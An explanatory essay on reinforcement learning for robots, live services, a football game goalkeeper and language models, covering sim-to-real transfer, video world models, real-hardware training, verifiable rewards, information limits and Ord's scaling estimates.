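In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the robotics researcher Kyle Vedder (2026) expects robots to follow the same path as language models, which first learned to imitate text and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning. Robot models today mostly imitate human demonstrations and are still unreliable. People usually correct a robot's mistakes and train it on the corrections, but Vedder considers it unworkable to do this for every new task. He thinks the remaining research problem is to make reinforcement learning work for robots.

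Vedder has "a high degree of confidence" that the solution will be "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". Engineers would record a real scene, rebuild it in a conventional physics simulator, train the policy there and transfer it to the real robot. This would reduce the work of building each simulation by hand, and the physics would still come from explicit equations that engineers can inspect and randomise.

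Some recent work supports Vedder. *Zero-HLM* (2026) reconstructs real scenes with realistic images and simulated physics, then generates varied demonstrations in them for a humanoid that walks and handles objects. The resulting policy, trained entirely in simulation, worked on the real robot. Because it learned from generated demonstrations, the result supports the first and last steps of Vedder's plan more than the reinforcement learning in between.

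Companies are also investing in training robots in simulation. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes software that turns one physical task into many reusable simulations. The software comes from SceniX, a company that joined World Labs in July. World Labs has a commercial interest in this approach, so its claims are weaker evidence than published trials.

### Video models as simulators

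The essay *learned sims* argues that conventional simulators will reach a limit, as computer vision did before deep learning. Programmers cannot describe everything a robot might encounter, so the simulator will have to be learned from data. Such a simulator is a world model like those in Atari agents, except that it predicts video of real scenes and learns from a far wider range of recordings.

The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* describes a world model trained on 44,000 hours of first-person human video. Nvidia then trained it further on a particular robot so it could connect the robot's motor commands to their effects. The model can run for more than a minute before becoming unstable.

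Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared the two kinds of simulator directly. They started with a vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that receives images and an instruction and produces robot movements. They then trained one copy in a video model and another in SIMPLER, a conventional simulator built to resemble the real set-up. In the video model, the policy attempted each task in groups of eight, GPT-4o judged from the generated video whether each attempt had succeeded, and a version of GRPO updated the policy. An automated laboratory tested the results on a real arm, with 50 trials per task for the policy trained in the video model:

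| Task | Before reinforcement learning | After training in SIMPLER | After training in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The video model led on three of the four tasks, even though its training set did not include them and SIMPLER's included copies of them. Reinforcement learning also mattered. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the same video model to generate successful examples for the policy to imitate, success on the two eggplant tasks reached only 10 and 17 percent.

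The rewards differed as well as the simulators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect. The original policy rarely completed tasks in SIMPLER, so the researchers gave partial rewards for progress there, because almost every attempt would otherwise have scored zero. They also developed the winning method themselves and compared the simulators on only four tasks with one type of arm. The results are good evidence that a video model can be a useful simulator, but only weak evidence against Vedder's proposal, since a better reconstruction of the scene might have closed the gap.

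Video models can also make mistakes that a physics engine would not, such as letting an object vanish or jump into the gripper. If the judge counts such an attempt as a success, training reinforces the behaviour that led to it. RLinf's *WoVR* calls these "hallucinated successes". It starts some simulated attempts from key moments partway through a task, so that errors have fewer steps to build up, and it keeps updating the video model as the policy changes. The updates matter because a learned model is least reliable where the policy behaves differently from the recordings, and training increases that difference.

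Video models are also slow, and Paxton describes powerful ones as often too expensive for training entirely inside them. DreamDojo generates ten frames a second, so one copy would take about 94 days to generate the 81 million steps that IMPALA needed to match people on a version of CoinRun. Sharma and colleagues needed only one to two days on four graphics cards, because their pretrained policy could already do part of the job and each attempt lasted at most 40 steps. Video models are therefore much more practical for improving a pretrained policy than for training one from random weights.

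## Learning directly on real machines and live services

Many useful systems have no adequate simulator. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) pointed out in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that some, such as the cooling plant of a data centre, are too complex to model. Others vary too much, such as a robot arm that assembles whatever object arrives and would need a new simulation for each object. In these cases the agent has to learn on the real system, where experience comes slowly and mistakes have consequences.

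### Nine obstacles and their measured effects

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles that are rare in simulated benchmarks but common in practice:

- The agent may have to learn from the fixed logs of an older controller.
- It can collect only a little new experience.
- It may have very many inputs and possible actions.
- It has to respect safety limits, even while it is learning.
- It cannot observe everything that matters, such as wear in a motor, and the system changes over time.
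- The reward is unclear or combines conflicting aims.
- Operators want to understand why the agent acts as it does.
- The agent has to choose each action in time.
- Actions, observations or rewards arrive late.

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) measured all of these obstacles except the demand for explanations. They added each one to simulated tasks and trained two leading algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes per task.

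Except on a walking humanoid, delayed rewards did little harm until the delay reached about 100 steps, because the agent could still connect a reward with the action that led to it. Delayed actions and observations did much more harm. Irrelevant extra inputs slowed learning but barely changed the final result on three of the four tasks. Faulty sensors reduced performance significantly, and occasional dropouts were worse than readings that froze at their last value.

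Learning from logs was particularly difficult. D4PG learned nothing useful from them on any task. CRR, an algorithm that imitates the logged actions it estimates to be better than average, performed decently on two tasks and failed on the other two.

The researchers then combined mild versions of most of the obstacles. Actions and observations arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late, and each sensor fault lasted one step and had a 1 percent chance of occurring. Individually, these changes left performance close to the best possible. Together, they had a large effect (a perfect score is 1,000):

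| Task | D4PG, no obstacles | D4PG, mild | D4PG, medium | DMPO, no obstacles | DMPO, mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 860 | 482 | 175 | 859 | 464 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 978 | 474 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 998 | 568 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 788 | 1 |

Testing obstacles one at a time can therefore make an algorithm look much more robust than it is. But neither algorithm was designed for these conditions, so the scores are a baseline for other methods to improve on. For example, an agent that also receives its recent actions and observations can learn to allow for a delay.

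### Learning to walk in an hour

Some robots learn on hardware starting from random weights. According to Ibarz and colleagues, simple skills such as opening a door or stacking Lego blocks take two to four hours to learn with off-policy methods. On-policy methods usually need about ten times as much experience, although careful tuning can reduce this to two or three times as much on some tasks. The resulting skills usually work only with the objects the robot practised on.

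In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained robots with Dreamer, the world-model method that also plays Atari games. Their four-legged robot started on its back and learned without a simulator or demonstrations. It rolled over within five minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. At 20 actions a second, an hour is about 72,000 steps, fewer than an agent gets in the Atari 100k test. SAC, the model-free method they used for comparison, learned to roll over in the same time but did not learn to stand.

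When the researchers then began pushing the robot with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. The policies in most stress tests have fixed weights and can't adapt this way.

The design made the task easier. The reward had five parts, which guided the robot from lying to standing to walking, and a filter removed jerky commands that could damage the motors. People also moved the robot when it reached the edge of the practice area. The published learning curve comes from a single run, so it shows that the robot can learn to walk in an hour but not how reliably the method works.

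A robot arm took longer to learn to move balls between two bins, because it learned from camera images and received rewards only for grasping and releasing a ball. It improved little during the first two hours but moved 2.5 balls a minute within eight hours, close to the speed of people who controlled the arm with a joystick. PPO and Rainbow learned only to pick up a ball, which earned one point, and drop it back into the same bin, which lost that point.

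### Demonstrations and corrections

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, taught robot arms much harder skills, each in one to two and a half hours. The robots fitted a timing belt, assembled parts of a computer and knocked a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Luo and colleagues report near-perfect success on almost all tasks.

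HIL-SERL, a system for training robots, reduces the amount of practice they need in several ways. It starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the network that processes camera images is pretrained on a large collection of photographs. A person watches the robot practise and can take over with a hand controller when it goes wrong. The off-policy algorithm stores these corrections and draws half of every training batch from the demonstrations. A second network detects whether the robot has completed the task, so nobody has to design a detailed reward.

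People therefore do much of the exploration. In the hidden-sequence task, for example, a single demonstration would show the whole sequence. The robot also learns from corrections what to do in situations that its own mistakes create and that successful demonstrations rarely include.

To measure what reinforcement learning added, Luo and colleagues trained imitation policies with the same amount of human data. The policies trained with reinforcement learning had roughly twice the average success rate and completed tasks 1.8 times as fast. How much practice the human help saved is less clear. The researchers found human corrections crucial on difficult tasks, but an earlier version of the system had handled simpler tasks with demonstrations alone.

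HIL-SERL is still a standard baseline in 2026. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares it with a newer method on five real tasks, including precise assembly and handling deformable objects. Each task again starts with 20 demonstrations, and people correct the robot during practice, so this line of work still depends on human help. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes further successors, some of which adjust pretrained robot models. It criticizes them for using reinforcement learning to learn the whole task instead of dividing it into stages, and for not explicitly addressing changes in the camera images.

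### Practice for a pretrained robot model

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with much more prior knowledge. Their company, Physical Intelligence, had pretrained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. For each new task, the model first imitated demonstrations of that task and then improved through practice.

Every step of an attempt costs one point, and failure brings a large extra penalty, so the critic in effect predicts how many more steps the robot needs. Suppose it predicts 1,000 steps, and after 50 steps of movement it predicts another 900. The advantage of those movements is

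$$A = \big[-50 + (-900)\big] - (-1000) = +50$$

because they brought the robot 50 steps closer to finishing than the critic had expected. The software labels movements "positive" if their advantage is above a threshold and "negative" otherwise. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy then learns to reproduce all the recorded movements, with the label as an extra input. When the robot works, it always receives the label "positive", which makes the policy choose the better kind of movement.

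This method can learn from old and failed attempts as well as good ones. It also avoids PPO's probability ratio, which is hard to calculate for a model that produces movements by gradually refining random noise.

In one experiment, four robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts without human corrections. They made a total of 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and afterwards folded about 50 percent more items per hour. If every attempt used the full limit of 200 seconds, the two rounds took about 33 robot-hours, or a little over eight hours with all four robots working at once. Those 33 hours are well under 1 percent of the hours of demonstrations used in pretraining.

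Assembling cardboard boxes took more practice, with 600 unaided attempts per round and 360 during which a person could intervene. Output fell after the first round, then rose to twice the original level after the second. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate. The baseline was the same model after imitation training, so these gains come from practice and corrections rather than a larger model.

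Practice can also remove a specific fault. In a test with one T-shirt, the original policy often left the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time.

The new method far outperformed PPO on the same recorded data. Amin and colleagues argue that PPO had a slight advantage because the data came from better policies than its own, but PPO is an on-policy method, and they had to restrict its updates severely to keep it stable. The comparison is a good reason to avoid using PPO on stored robot data, but it does not show how PPO would perform if it could collect new attempts after every update.

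The robots ran for long periods, including 13 hours of making espresso, but during training they still needed people to judge whether attempts had succeeded, reset the scene and make corrections. They mostly tried small variations on what they could already do, so the method depends on a starting policy that sometimes succeeds, as the theory of training from a base model would predict.

### Cooling systems

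Data centres have extensive logs but can run few experiments, since overheating can damage equipment. The logs are of limited use for learning about unsafe conditions, because a well-run data centre rarely breaks its safety limits.

Lazic and colleagues (2018), in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, let an agent make limited changes to the cooling of a Google server floor. After a few hours of exploration, it could regulate temperature and airflow safely and more efficiently than the existing controllers. The agent planned ahead using a simple learned linear model rather than a deep neural network, so its fast learning is evidence for model-based control, not for deep RL.

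*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later trial by Google and DeepMind at two commercial facilities, with reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent. The system had to learn from existing data and meet the operators' constraints throughout. The trial is good evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a working plant, but two sites are too few to predict the savings elsewhere.

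Cooling studies, like most reports from live services, come from the organisations that built the systems, and those organisations have little reason to publish failed trials. The reports can show that gains are possible under certain safeguards, but not how often such projects succeed.

### Recommendations and code suggestions

Recommendation services have far more data than a robot, but other obstacles are worse. According to Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, a service may have to choose among millions of items within milliseconds, and a user's full response may take weeks to appear. The service also can't observe what the user was thinking or whether they saw the suggestion.

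Before trying a new policy on users, a company can estimate its performance from logs. One method, importance sampling, multiplies the return of each logged episode by the same kind of probability ratio that PPO uses, taken over all the steps:

$$\hat J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here n is the number of episodes and G is the return of each one. The estimate becomes unreliable over long episodes. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely to choose each of 100 logged actions, that episode's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or almost 14,000, so a few episodes can determine the result. The method also gives no information about actions the old policy never tried. A live trial on a small share of users is more reliable, but it exposes those users to the policy's mistakes.

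Coding assistants receive quicker feedback. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the software company Cursor described how it trains a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and no suggestion earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor collects feedback on the current model's suggestions, updates the model and releases the new version, so the training is on-policy and needs no simulated programmer.

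The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the total number accepted would have hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was mostly fewer unwanted suggestions. Acceptance is only a rough measure of quality, because a programmer can accept code that later turns out to contain a mistake.

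### A goalkeeper for a commercial football game

A simulator can also be too slow. In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) trained a goalkeeper for *EA SPORTS FC 25*, made by their employer, Electronic Arts. Even without detailed graphics, the game produced only 120 steps of experience a second on a standard development machine. Standard SAC took about four days to match the game's hand-written goalkeeper, which is a long time when developers keep changing the game.

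Their improved version trained in 18 to 24 hours in total and surpassed the hand-written goalkeeper. The new version started from recordings of that goalkeeper, practised on gradually harder situations, and periodically reset its networks, much as BBF does. Removing the resets and extra updates hurt performance most. Without the recordings, it learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final result.

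The main run had 600,000 training steps. If each step used one new sample, collecting them at full speed would take 83 minutes, so updates and other work presumably took much of the remaining time. If so, faster simulation alone might save less time than you would expect from the low sampling speed.

On 2,000 test shots of a kind not used in training, the new goalkeeper saved 73.5 percent and the old one 65.6 percent. The gain is 7.9 percentage points, although the paper describes it as almost ten. The new goalkeeper did slightly worse on 344 situations designed by experts, passing 91.5 percent compared with 94 percent for the old one, but most of those tests were written with the old system in mind.

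An experienced player also scored less often against the new goalkeeper than the old one, in 25.3 percent of short games compared with 29.1 percent. With 400 games, a difference this small could easily be chance. The player found the new goalkeeper's movements more realistic, which matters more in a commercial game than maximising the save rate. The designers had penalised unnecessary movement because the agent never gets tired and could otherwise save more shots by moving constantly.

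Sestini and colleagues also tested whether they could correct particular weaknesses without repeating the full training. They tuned the goalkeeper on three difficult situations in turn, mixing old experience with new, which took three to six hours each time. The table gives success rates in percent:

| Situation | Before tuning | After tuning on A | After tuning on B | After tuning on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
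| Last phase of original training | 90.0 | 88.0 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| A | 28.4 | 77.6 | 70.4 | 69.0 |
| B | 13.8 | 0.1 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 14.0 |

Average performance improved, but tuning on situation A almost eliminated success on B, and after success on B had recovered, tuning on C reduced it again. Mixing in old experience therefore reduces forgetting but does not prevent it. Developers who update an agent this way have to repeat all their earlier tests after each correction. Electronic Arts nevertheless adopted the method for the next release of the game.

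## Reinforcement learning on language models

A language model can practise mathematics without a robot or live users because a computer can check its answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this check as the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The check may compare the final answer with a known solution or run a program against unit tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) credits the method with substantial gains in mathematics and programming, where it can score many attempts without anyone reading them.

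In each training step, the model writes several answers to every problem in a batch, and an algorithm such as GRPO reinforces the answers that pass grading. The same problem can come up many times, so the numbers of problems, attempts and tokens are separate measures of how much data a run uses. A run can use very few problems and still need millions of attempts.

### How much a pass or a fail can teach

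Information theory limits what a model can learn from one attempt. If the model passes with probability p, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is one bit, at a pass rate of 50 percent, when the result is as uncertain as a coin toss. At a pass rate of 1 percent, the result carries only 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits, because the model almost always fails and another failure is no surprise.

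Pretraining shows the model the correct continuation instead. If the model gave that continuation a probability of p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits, which is most when the model knows least:

| Probability of the correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

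A pass-or-fail reward gives a model more information than the correct answer would only when the model already succeeds more than half the time. If every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computation, a model that starts with a very low pass rate spends most of its training at pass rates where rewards provide almost no information.

The length of the attempts makes reinforcement learning compare even less favorably with pretraining. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that a model well into pretraining learns about 3 bits from each token. Picking one token out of a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits, but the model can already guess much of what comes next. As a rough check, Ord divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights by its number of training tokens and also gets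 about 3 bits per token.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward only after writing the whole answer. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American mathematics competition. A reward of one bit per 10,000 tokens provides 0.0001 bits per token, a thirty-thousandth of what pretraining provides. For programming tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt needs a million tokens, which reduces the fraction to a three-millionth.

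Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Partial credit can carry more than one bit. Much of what a model learns in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, has little value. He suspects that the main loss with reinforcement learning is breadth. A model could become very good at the tasks it practises without picking up the many unplanned skills that came with pretraining, much as training an Atari agent on one game usually hindered it on another.

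### Why a few bits might be enough

Language models often improve within tens of reinforcement learning updates and can master a task within hundreds or thousands, much faster than these numbers would predict. A hypothesis from July 2026 is that this speed can be explained by what the bits are about.

Pretraining rewards the model for predicting every token, but most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right, so for solving the problem they are mostly noise. A pass or fail provides very little information, but all of it concerns the goal. One hypothesis is that pretraining improves the model until this noise hides any further progress on a particular task, and a cleaner signal then lets it improve quickly. Similarly, when engineers lower the learning rate late in pretraining, the updates become less noisy and the prediction error drops suddenly before levelling off again.

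The few bits of information that rewards provide are enough only if the base model is already close to what the task requires. Reinforcement learning could not teach a network English from random weights, because that takes far more information. The same shortage would explain why Atari agents that start with random weights learn slowly. Developers of language models therefore often add a stage of "mid-training" on examples that resemble the later tasks, which raises the pass rate and leaves less to learn from rewards. Training toward a narrow goal would also explain why models improve unevenly, with large gains on the training tasks and small gains or losses elsewhere.

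The hypothesis also predicts that larger networks help little when rewards are the only source of information. This fits the experiments on very deep networks, where extra layers helped with a self-supervised objective but not with SAC. Procgen agents are a counterexample, since they learned only from rewards and still learned faster with wider networks.

Its proponent also argues from experience that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. World-Gymnast found the same with a robot arm, which succeeded far less often after imitating successful attempts in the video model than after reinforcement learning. Neither result measures noise directly, and the difference could arise solely because imitation ignores failed attempts.

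### Sensitivity to stale data

DQN learns well from a large store of old experience, but training a language model on answers from a slightly older version of itself can make progress stall or collapse. Even tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them can have the same effect.

Under the same hypothesis, this is a trade-off between variance and bias. Reusing old data makes the estimated gradient less noisy (lower variance) but skews it systematically (higher bias). For an agent with random weights, noise is the main problem, and an update in roughly the right direction is still an improvement. But pretraining has already tuned a language model so well that a small update in the wrong direction is likely to make it worse.

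A simpler explanation is that long outputs could cause much of the sensitivity, without any effect from pretraining. If two versions of a model differ by just 0.1 percent in the probability of each token, their probabilities for a 10,000-token answer can differ by a factor of 1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. PPO and GRPO avoid correcting by such extreme factors because they use a separate ratio for each token, but the correction is then incomplete.

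Physical Intelligence's pretrained robot model learned well from old attempts by labelled imitation but not with PPO. The difficulty of learning from old attempts may therefore come more from policy gradients than from pretrained models in general.

### Training on a single problem

If the base model needs only a few bits, a very small set of problems might be enough. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained for mathematics, on a single algebra problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its accuracy on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0 to 74.0 percent. Training on 1,209 problems instead raised it to 75.2 percent.

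One problem does not mean little experience. Each training step contained 128 copies of it, and the model wrote eight answers to each copy, or 1,024 attempts in total:

| Step | Attempts so far | MATH500 accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36.0% | 59.6% |
| 20 | 20,480 | 53.8% | 83.6% |
| 60 | 61,440 | 69.8% | 97.4% |
| 500 | 512,000 | 70.4% | 96.6% |
| 1,860 | 1,904,640 | 74.0% | 94.2% |

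Almost 90% of the improvement came in the first 60 steps, which is consistent with the claim that gains appear quickly. In the first 20 steps, accuracy rose by almost 18 points, and the rewards carried at most 20,480 bits of information, or about 2.5 kilobytes.

But much of the model's improvement came from learning to present an answer. Before training, it often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and it put its answer in the required box only 60 percent of the time. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong, accuracy rose by about 29 points. Rewarding correct answers added another 7.4, so the format accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total gain. Even 20 training steps with no reward, only a term that encourages more varied output, raised accuracy to 63.4 percent.

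Some of the improvement was also possible without training. Putting the wind problem in the prompt as an example raised the small model's accuracy to 59.0 percent. The seven-billion-parameter version reached 75.4 percent this way, compared with 79.2 percent after reinforcement learning on the same problem.

The gains later in the run are harder to explain by the amount of information in the rewards. By step 100, the model was solving its one problem almost every time, so the rewards carried almost no new information. Average accuracy on six benchmarks still rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Wang and colleagues suggest that the term that encourages varied output kept the model trying new approaches, while the reward favored those that still worked. By step 1,860, its reasoning on the wind problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to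 the test problems were still readable.

Other models gained less. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 40.8 to 45.8 percent, and an already post-trained version of the Qwen model improved from 73.4 to 74.6 percent. The choice of problem also mattered. Training on one that the model almost never solved raised accuracy to only 45.0 percent. The method therefore works best when the base model has abilities it rarely shows.

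*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on an artificial problem that combined several subjects improved it more. These results make it less likely that the effect depends on one lucky problem, although the gains might come from better formatting, which could help in every subject.

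### Changing 4 percent of the tokens

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much training changes a model's answers by comparing Qwen3-4B-Base with a GRPO-trained version on 120 AIME problems. In one test, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two disagreed on the most likely one. This affected about 4 percent of tokens.

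| How the answer is written | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's top choice wherever the two disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Taking 4 percent of the tokens from the trained model recovered about 90 percent of the improvement, and taking only the opening word recovered 35 percent. The trained model almost always opens with "Alright", which seems to lead into a longer and more careful style of reasoning. Rules for inserting reflective words such as "Wait" did not have the same effect as the later borrowed tokens, so the trained model must also have learned where to change its approach.

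These results support the idea that the base model is already close to the trained one. But 4 percent of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. The answers with borrowed tokens were almost twice as long as the base model's. Choosing those tokens also required running the whole trained model at every step, so the percentage does not measure how many bits of information the model learned in training.

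### Whether training goes beyond the base model

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. One way to investigate is to give each model many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. This measure is called pass@k. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

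Suppose the base model solves one problem 10 percent of the time and another 1 percent of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. On one attempt, the trained model averages 45 percent and the base model 5.5 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second, for an average of 96 percent. The trained model averages only 50 percent because it still never solves the second problem.

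Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. As training progressed, accuracy on the first attempt rose, but the range of problems the model could solve shrank.

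Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes every unit test.

Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results, and all fell far short of what the base model could do with 256 attempts. By contrast, training on a stronger model's answers extended the range of problems the model could solve. This would be expected from the information argument, because such answers provide a signal at every token.

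Zhang and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this. With 256 attempts, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5 percent of the AIME problems and the trained model 61.4 percent, so training had reduced variety more than the higher accuracy required. With 16 attempts, though, the trained model solved 40 percent and the base model 30 percent.

They also tested whether the benefit comes simply from favouring answers the base model already considers likely. A sampling method that does this without training improved accuracy on MATH500 by about two points but gave no consistent benefit on the AIME. At least with that method and the same length limit, favouring likely answers was not enough to reproduce the benefit.

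*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a curriculum, which moves from easier problems to harder ones, can take a model beyond the capacity of its base model. Direct practice on a hard problem is almost useless if the model solves it once in a million attempts, but the problem becomes learnable if practice on easier ones first raises that rate to one in a hundred. Yue and colleagues' results do not rule this out, because the models they tested for mathematics were trained mostly on fixed collections of problems. They themselves suggest more training, better exploration and interaction over several turns as ways to overcome the limit.

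The dispute also depends on what counts as an ability. Someone who can check answers automatically can run a model 256 times and keep the answer that passes. Without an automatic check, one correct answer among 255 wrong ones is of little use, so a model that answers correctly the first time has a practical advantage even if it has learned nothing new.

### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

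The formula for H(p) suggests using problems that the model solves about half the time. These problems also suit GRPO, which learns only from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail. With eight attempts per problem, the chance of such a mix is 99 percent at a pass rate of one half but only 57 percent at one in ten.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes many methods for selecting the most useful training problems and attempts. Some estimate a problem's difficulty from a few attempts before devoting more computation to it. Others learn to skip problems whose attempts are likely to get identical scores, or keep only the attempts whose rewards differ most. According to the survey, concentrating on the most useful examples can weaken learning of rarer ones. A problem's usefulness also changes as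 the model improves, so no fixed set of problems stays the best throughout training.

In *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first select a fifth of the problems for diversity, difficulty and influence on training. During training, they skip problems that seem to leave little to explore and return to those the model has practised too little. This was 1.85 times as fast as GRPO on the full set for the 2024 AIME and 1.66 times as fast for the 2025 AIME. Using a fifth of the problems saved less than half the time because most of the training time goes to generating attempts.

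### Ord's scaling estimate

Selecting problems well reduces the computation a training run needs, but how much a model gains from a larger run is a separate question. Ord estimated this gain in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. In the chart for o1, the first of these models, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the AIME from about 33 to 66 percent. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation per answer raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

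On a logarithmic scale, the benefit of more training thus rises about half as steeply as the benefit of more computation per answer. Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times as much computation per answer takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

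He then compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining as the one before. Earlier research suggests that 1,000 times as much computation per answer gives a similar benefit. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computation per answer does, so an equivalent jump would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

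Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had started with so little of it. If a tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 percent of the cost of pretraining, the total cost rises by about 9 percent. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's Grok 4 seemed to have reached that point in July 2025. In the first version of his paper, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected cheap growth to end after another tenfold increase. The later preprint allows for a 10-fold or 100-fold increase.

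Critics raised several objections in the online discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale*. One is that low information efficiency cannot explain the shallower slope. Suppose performance is a + b log C, where C is the amount of computation. If reinforcement learning wastes a constant share of it and effectively uses only C/c, then

$$a + b\log\frac{C}{c} = (a - b\log c) + b\log C$$

The curve moves down but its slope b stays the same. The slope falls only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on.

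Ord accepted this and pointed to the length of the answers. DeepSeek-R1's answers grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If the computation per step grows linearly, the total grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope, which means reinforcement learning would need twice as many factors of ten as pretraining. But Ord's million-fold figure implies three times as many. The critic who raised the objection guessed that the true multiple was between 1.5 and 2. At 2, a jump would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of a million.

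Another critic argued that training and longer reasoning are not interchangeable, because a weak model stops improving at some point however long it reasons, and training can raise that limit. Ord replied that he counts the higher limit as part of the benefit of training, since he thinks reinforcement learning helps mostly by making longer reasoning useful. But he added that users must then pay for the longer reasoning each time they run the model.

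The estimate also rests on very little data. OpenAI published training curves for only one benchmark, and other companies mostly keep theirs secret. The published points probably come from the middle of an S-shaped curve, as Ord notes, so extending the line by another factor of a million is risky. Better training methods or better problems could also change the slope.

### When the grader is wrong

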